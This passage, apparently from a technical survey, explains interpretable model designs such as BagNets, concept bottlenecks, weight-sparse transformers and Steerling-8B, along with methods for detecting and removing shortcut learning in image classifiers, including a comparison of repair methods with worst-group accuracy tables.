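Additive models have the same difficulty with images. Agarwal and colleagues note that such models are interpretable only if their inputs are. An additive model of a 224 × 224 colour photograph would have 150,528 curves, each showing the effect of one brightness value at one fixed position. It would also be a poor classifier. If each pixel is either black or white, two neighbouring pixels form an edge when exactly one of them is white. This is exclusive-or again, so the model couldn't recognise both black-white and white-black pairs as edges.

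Adding up larger pieces of the image works much better. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. This limits the receptive field of each result in the last convolutional layer to a small patch. In the resulting BagNet, the evidence for a class is an average over all *P* patches:

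evidence(class) = (1/*P*) Σₚ **w**(class) · φ(patch *p*)

Here φ is the deep network that turns a patch into 2,048 numbers, and **w** holds the class's weights. A heatmap of the terms shows exactly how much each patch contributed, and making it doesn't require choosing a baseline. If two areas are far enough apart that no patch overlaps both, greying out both changes the evidence by the sum of the changes from greying out each one alone.

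With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the network included the right ImageNet category in its top five predictions for 87.6% of photographs, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary network. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%. The design runs more slowly, at about 155 images a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it shrinks the image less between layers.

The patches that contributed the most evidence exposed some shortcuts. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They identified book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, so they confused them with printed T-shirts. In one photograph, both a BagNet and VGG-16 mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the most influential patches showed the green edges of sliced cucumber.

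BagNets ignore how patches are arranged in an image, so five separate wheels would supply more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does. The design would be useless for a task such as checking whether a tube on an X-ray ends above or below the collarbone, if the two are too far apart to fit in one patch. The 3,267 numbers in each patch also still pass through an ordinary deep network. The heatmap shows exactly which patches supplied the evidence, but a person has to look at a patch and guess whether the network responded to the fingers, the green or the blur between them.

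### Named concepts and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck makes the terms of the sum meaningful by giving each one a name. Koh and colleagues described the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network turns the input **x** into a short list of concepts **c**, and a second function predicts the answer from **c** alone. If the second function is linear,

**c** = *g*(**x**),  *output* = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ

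One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from ten concepts that doctors use, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another was to identify bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The models predicted the concepts accurately and did the final task about as well as standard networks. A radiologist who disagrees with the model's score for bone spurs can change it and get a new grade immediately.

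This approach requires many labels, about 364,000 for the knee task, or ten for each X-ray. The network probably can't use any helpful sign that isn't among those labeled.

In practice it may not be lost, because a concept's value can carry other information, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose the score for bone spurs is 0.9 for patients at one hospital and 0.8 at another. Both values mean "present" to a reader, but a weight of 10 turns the difference into a whole grade. Training may produce such a code if it helps with the final task, since it usually minimises

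loss = task loss + λ · concept loss

and a small λ makes inaccurate concepts cheap. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses λ = 1 for the knees but only 0.01 for the birds, and acknowledges that the results depend heavily on this choice.

The bird labels can also cause a different error. Every training photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, even if a branch hides the wing. A network therefore achieves the lowest concept loss by inferring the wing's colour from whatever else identifies the species, including the background.

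Koh and colleagues address leakage by training the two stages separately and giving the second one the true concept labels. The second stage then never learns to use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but it also isn't trained on the first stage's mistakes. Separate training doesn't affect how the first stage finds the concepts. The first stage could still predict bone spurs from the hospital's metal marker, and a reader would see only that the grade depended on bone spurs.

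### Language models with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the number of connections without deciding what any of them should mean, because nobody has a short list of concepts that covers everything a language model writes. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

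They then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of internal units and the connections between them, that could do the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely reduced performance on its task.

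The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. An early layer computes two values for the opening mark. One signals that it is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit yielded a prediction about new inputs. The model closes a list with one bracket or two based on a signal for opening brackets, averaged over all the preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to omit the second bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the researchers derived the failure from the circuit before they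 observed it.

Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team doubts that they will ever reach the frontier. The team also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps to translate between their internal values. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's output as expected, though a second test, on colons, had a weaker effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

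A small circuit explains one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a description of each weight that holds everywhere. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech". They scored each rule by

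score = min( *R*, 1 − *R*′ )

where *R* is the share of the lost accuracy that returns when the weight is active only where the rule applies, and *R*′ is the share that returns when it is active only elsewhere. A rule had to score at least 0.75 on average over ten fresh samples of text, and reliably so.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The share was 9.6% in a 2026 successor by Drori, which joins a sparse core to an ordinary output layer to recover some of the lost ability. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short rule. Some may need a longer one, and many have effects too small to measure well.

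Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restrict activity instead of weights. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories. The dense part of each layer has 8,192 hidden units, and only the eight most active pass anything on. A language model described 100 units and then used the descriptions to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many hidden units. In "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. Without those 11, "eat" still had 20% of its usual probability, so other units also contributed.

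### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs applied two of these ideas, familiar removal and named concepts, to Steerling-8B, a much larger language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, and all the figures are the company's own.

Steerling-8B learns to fill in tokens that have been randomly replaced with a mask. Because masked text is a normal input for the model, replacing a word with the mask to see how the output changes avoids the problem of unfamiliar baselines. However, the scores the company displays come from Integrated Gradients, which also uses blends of the mask's vector and the word's, and training doesn't include these blends. Masking also hurt performance when the schedule hid most of the text late in the first stage of training. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,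 fell by about a quarter from its peak, and the company had to change the schedule to recover it.

The second feature is a concept layer just before the output, with about 4% of the parameters. It splits the transformer's final vector **h** for each token into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **r**

The vector **k** is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, which an automated system had labelled throughout the training text. The vector **u** does the same for 101,196 concepts without names, and **r** is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score for any next token *y* is exactly

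score(*y*) = **k**·**w**(*y*) + **u**·**w**(*y*) + **r**·**w**(*y*)

and **k**·**w**(*y*) splits further into one number for each named concept. After the second stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for a token.

Unlike a true bottleneck, this layer lets everything through, because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts miss, so the three always add up to the original vector. Guide Labs discourages the model from relying on the remainder by randomly dropping parts of it during training. The company kept the remainder because removing it entirely from a smaller model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%.

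According to Madsen and colleagues, concepts account for 87.6% of the prediction. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share that a person can read may be much smaller. It also adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the two kinds of concepts contribute +5 and −4 and the remainder contributes +1, concepts account for 90% by this measure, although the remainder supplies half of the total score of 2.

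The unnamed concepts and the remainder could carry grammar and style, but also a shortcut such as a guess at the user's sex. A training penalty discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but it detects only linear correlations. The names are also imperfect, and an automatic judge rated how well they match the words their concepts promote at 3.77 out of 5 on average. The layer also explains only the last step. The 32 transformer layers before it detect which concepts are present, and how they do so is as hard to interpret as in any other model.

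The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%, and the best of them, OLMo 2, scored 67.3%. The company bases its claim to be within about 10% of similar models on the two averages. After it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on another set of tests, about a quarter below its peers' 45.4%.

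These comparisons don't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in data, computation and training method. Guide Labs also trained models with and without the layer, and found that the reduction did not grow with model size. This evidence is more relevant, but those models all had far fewer than 8 billion parameters.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

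Breiman wrote in 2001 that the most accurate predictors are usually not the simple ones. Rudin and Carlson disagree, arguing that it's nearly always possible to find a model that is both accurate and interpretable, even among deep networks. The Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict equally well, supports this claim, since a large set of such models may well include an interpretable one. They also argue that explanations of opaque models can mislead. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong on some inputs, and a user can't tell which.

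For tables, the evidence mostly favours Rudin and Carlson. One readable model came within 0.002 of the ordinary network at predicting deaths in intensive care, and another was the best of five methods on the pneumonia data. A readable model did worse on house prices, but a designer could reduce the gap by adding a joint surface for latitude and longitude, which a person can still read as a map.

For networks that take raw arrays as input, the answer depends on how much of the computation has to be readable. BagNets and Steerling-8B lose a moderate amount of accuracy, but only their final sum is readable, and ordinary deep networks compute its terms. Weight-sparse transformers make some of the computation itself readable, but they need 100 times as much compute or more. None of these designs makes the whole path from pixels or words to the answer readable while coming close to the accuracy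 of the best models. A larger Rashomon set doesn't settle the question, because a readable model of an image needs readable inputs, which a person or a program must first compute from the pixels.

Benchmark accuracy can also overstate how much is lost by keeping a network's input-output connections visible. If a doctor removes the asthma pattern from a pneumonia model, the model looks worse on the hospital's old records but is safer for deciding whom to send home.

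## Can a trained model be made to stop using a signal?

Developers can remove the effect of asthma from an additive pneumonia model by deleting one curve. An ordinary network has no such part, so they change its training data, loss function or internal values instead. They also need a better measure of success than average accuracy, which can be high even when a model relies entirely on a shortcut.

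Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of birds, and in 95 of them the background matches the bird. A model that uses only the background is right on those 95 and wrong on the other five, so its average accuracy is 95%. Researchers expose the problem by grouping the cases by class and shortcut:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 47, all right | 3, all wrong |
| Landbirds | 2, all wrong | 48, all right |

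*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% here. Average group accuracy gives the four groups equal weight, so it is 50%, no better than guessing.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

Nobody can draw up this table without knowing that the background matters. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, is the heatmap-grouping software that drew attention to the padding around aeroplanes. It first makes a heatmap for every picture, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output among the units of the layer before, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. SpRAy then compares each heatmap **h** with its nearest neighbours:

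similarity(*i*, *j*) = exp( −‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

Here σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. SpRAy uses these similarities to calculate a few coordinates for each heatmap, so that similar heatmaps lie close together and form clusters. If a classifier identifies some horses by their bodies and others by a copyright tag, their heatmaps should form separate clusters. A person still has to inspect the clusters and decide which ones reveal a shortcut.

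Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, work from a vision transformer's internal vectors instead of heatmaps. Their method uses the class labels but needs no labels for the shortcut:

1. Average each image's token vectors in the last layer, and sort the images into two clusters.
2. Take the 20 most typical images in each cluster, and pick the 200 patches whose attention keys differ most from those in the other cluster.
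3. Have a vision-language model describe these patches and a language model summarise the descriptions.

A person or a program can then choose the cluster that contains the shortcut. The program looks for a cluster dominated by one class, where the model is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the other. On photographs of skin lesions, the summaries mentioned blue and yellow circles. These were bandages, which appeared in 1,000 of the 2,000 benign training images and only ten of the malignant ones.

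To repair the model, the researchers removed patches that resembled the suspicious ones from every image and refitted the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 74.7% on the skin lesions, and from 37.3% to 81.7% on knee X-rays to which the researchers had added a hospital tag. But each of these two datasets had one known shortcut that covered a small area. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the researchers expected the method to find gender, but it picked out clothing colour, jewellery and neckties.

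Once someone has found a few examples of a shortcut, software can help find the rest. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) calculate the direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut, and rank all images by how far they lie along it. Experts check the top of the list and correct the labels, and then the software recalculates the direction.

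### How the repairs work

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over the weights: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

In the two-signal example with 5% exceptions, the average loss after 20 steps was about 0.14, but the loss on the exceptions was about 2.6. Group DRO would try to reduce the loss on the exceptions. In practice, it updates the weights using all groups at every step and gives more influence to groups with high losses. It also needs strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few minority cases and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

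*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) keeps every layer fixed except the last. It builds a balanced set with equally many cases from each group, and minimises

average over the balanced set of loss( **w** · φ(*x*), *y* )

where φ(*x*) is the fixed network's final vector and **w** holds the new last-layer weights. This is fast, but it assumes that the network has already learned to detect the core signal and merely gives it too little weight. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set.

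*Right for the Right Reasons* takes a mask for each training image, with *mᵢ* = 1 for pixels the model should ignore and 0 for the others, and penalises attributions inside the mask. With gradients as the attributions, a simple version is

loss + λ Σ ( *mᵢ* · ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* )²

In the two-signal model, penalising the shortcut adds λ*w*₁² to the loss. Weights of 0 and 1 are then the only ones that give a loss of zero, so weights of 0.3 and 0.1 no longer do. The method suits a shortcut confined to one region, such as a tag in a corner, but not a signal like sharpness, which is spread across the image. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that regularisation can also suppress core signals along with the shortcut.

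The *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) methods work on a direction **v** in the network's internal values. One way to get it is to take images of a single class and subtract the average internal vector of those without the shortcut from the average of those with it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) scales **v** to length 1 and replaces each internal vector **a** with

**a**′ = **a** − **v** ( **v** · (**a** − **z**) )

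where **z** is the average vector without the shortcut. Afterwards every image has the same value along **v**, so later layers can't use it. If the core signal's direction is at right angles to **v**, the projection leaves it intact, but if the two are only 30 degrees apart, half of the core signal's strength is lost. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead trains the network to be insensitive to movement along **v**, by minimising

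loss + λ ( ∇*f*(**a**) · **v** )²

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) adds edited pictures to the training data. An image generator edits each picture just enough to change the network's answer, say from "not smiling" to "smiling". A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, then judges whether the person in the edited picture really is smiling. If so, the network responded to the core signal. If only a watermark has become darker, the edited picture joins the training set with its old label, "not smiling", and the network trains further with the ordinary loss. These pictures add examples to the minority groups, so CFKD can work even when the original data contain no minority cases.

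Repairs to text models can be more direct. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) found and then switched off attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) that focused on shortcut words and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole input.

### Delzer and Bender's comparison

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested all of these image repairs except Right for the Right Reasons and the method of Kuhn and colleagues. They deliberately made the data scarce, as medical data often are.

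| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut had one value in 98% of one class and the opposite value in 98% of the other. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and only the other was skewed. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images for choosing between settings. The Follicles dataset had 1,507 images and kept its natural imbalance. The network was always a ResNet-18 trained from random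 weights.

The tables give accuracy on new images, in per cent. Four of the methods need group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran them with the true labels and, where they could, with labels found by SpRAy (results in brackets).

| Average group accuracy | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 (86.8) | 78.6 (76.1) | 61.3 (64.2) | 52.1 (52.1) |
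| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 (90.4) | 85.2 (76.2) | 77.1 (76.8) | 73.9 (68.8) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 (57.0) | 65.9 (64.6) | 56.3 (59.6) | 57.5 (54.0) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
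| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 (75.8) | 81.5 (76.5) | 81.0 (77.0) | 81.8 (77.5) |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 (68.8) | 76.6 (78.3) | 79.2 (73.5) | 82.7 (76.1) |

| Worst-group accuracy | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 (75.2) | 37.3 (39.7) | 50.3 (49.0) | 4.8 (5.0) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 (73.8) | 63.0 (32.2) | 58.8 (56.0) | 50.0 (45.2) |
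| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 (12.6) | 27.6 (34.6) | 4.8 (40.8) | 34.1 (18.8) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 (34.7) | 65.3 (32.2) | 75.6 (38.6) | 60.5 (57.5) |
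| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 (45.8) | 66.7 (66.7) | 66.7 (59.3) | 70.8 (66.7) |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on four, and RR-ClArC had the highest on three. CFKD's worst-group accuracy averaged 63.4% over all nine datasets, compared with 60.5% for RR-ClArC and 22.3% before any repair. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

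The comparison is not an independent test of CFKD. Bender introduced the method with Anders and colleagues in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and Delzer is a co-author, with Bender and colleagues, of *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). The set-up also favoured CFKD, because its teacher was a second network rather than a person, and that network was trained on balanced data in which the shortcut did not predict the label. The other methods received group labels but no such data. A pathologist might do as well as the second network, but would have to judge four edited pictures for every original.

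DFR, however, was at a disadvantage because its designers recommend refitting on images the network hasn't seen, and Delzer and Bender had none to spare. The network usually classified all 32 balanced images correctly before DFR started, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) also tested DFR on blond hair with gender as the shortcut, but with plentiful data, a pretrained network and the standard benchmark. DFR did far better there, raising worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 89.9%, while Group DRO reached 87.6%.

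### Two validation images

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On Squares the labels were almost perfect. On the symmetric Smiling data, it put 30 images into a minority group that should have had ten, and only 20% of them belonged there. On Blond it grouped people by background colour, and on Camelyon17 a black bar across some images interfered with the grouping. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. Someone who didn't know the shortcut would probably have done worse.

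Even perfect labels leave the problem of choosing settings, such as the layer to work on or the size of λ. Delzer and Bender picked the settings with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a minority group, a single one changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. Suppose 20 settings each produce a model that is right on 30% of the minority group, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one model gets both validation images right is

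1 − (1 − 0.3²)²⁰ = 85%

and that model would look like a complete success.

The results show this kind of noise. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. On Follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6%. It would have scored 81.1% if the researchers had calculated the direction **v** another way, but the worse version did better on the validation images. Gaps of a few points between methods in these tables therefore mean little. CFKD largely avoided the problem because its few choices depended on how often the teacher agreed with the network, not on the minority images.

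### When one shortcut replaces another

Each dataset in that comparison had one designated shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many points accuracy falls when the background, the object or both match the wrong type of car.

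| Method | Shortcut labelled | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Whenever the researchers labelled only one shortcut, the model became more vulnerable to the other. Group DRO with background labels more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong object. Methods that guess the groups from an early stage of training had the same problem. The network learned the background first and the object later, so any one stage revealed mainly one of the two shortcuts.

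Li and colleagues interpret this as the model relying more on the second shortcut. Alavi proves that accuracy can fall in the same way without the model relying more on it. In a simplified linear model, each signal has a fixed strength, and the model is right when the signals pointing to the correct answer outweigh the rest. Suppose the car has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 4. When only the object points to the wrong answer, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the model is right. Removing the background, which happened to offset the object, leaves 2 − 4 = −2, so the model is wrong even though the object's strength is still 4.

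When both shortcuts are wrong, the total improves from 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 to 2 − 4 = −2. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy for some other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this, since the drop with both shortcuts wrong shrank in every row. It is enough to remove shortcuts until the core signal outweighs those that remain.

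Alavi checked this on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, by editing training images so that one or both no longer predicted the bird. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when Alavi removed the background shortcut, to 85.8% when Alavi removed the watermark shortcut, and to 98.2% when Alavi removed both. In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four cut accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

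A network can also start using a signal it had ignored. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the complex signals only after the simple one was removed from the training data. If accuracy falls after a repair on the group with the second shortcut reversed, the network may have started relying on that shortcut, or it may have lost the first shortcut, which happened to favor the right answer there. To tell which, researchers would have to change only the second shortcut, before and after the repair, and compare how much the output changes.

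### Who decides what counts as a shortcut?

All these repairs depend on information that the training data don't contain. The original two-signal data, for example, don't show which signal will stop working. Group labels, masks and the teacher's verdicts in CFKD are different ways to supply that information.

Methods that don't use group labels rely on an assumption about what shortcuts look like, which may not hold. One such method, *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng et al., 2025), searches a model's internal values for patterns that make its predictions fragile, then retrains the model to ignore them. In Alavi's tests, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 88.5% on UrbanCars but left it at 55.1% on a dataset of dogs against misleading backgrounds.

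Automatic editing has its own risk, because the software may change the core signal and keep the old label. When Alavi removed only the background shortcut from the bird photographs and let 5% of the edits swap the bird as well, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. When the repair targeted both shortcuts, worst-group accuracy reached 78.9% with edits made by a real image generator and checked by other models, compared with 98% with exact edits. Most of the generator's edits left the bird intact but didn't change the background enough.

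Which signals a model should stop using depends on what the model is for, so even a perfect detector of signals would not be enough to choose them. Kuhn and colleagues point out that Chinese characters may be a shortcut when the task is to recognise a cardboard box, but a core signal when the task is to work out where a photograph was taken.
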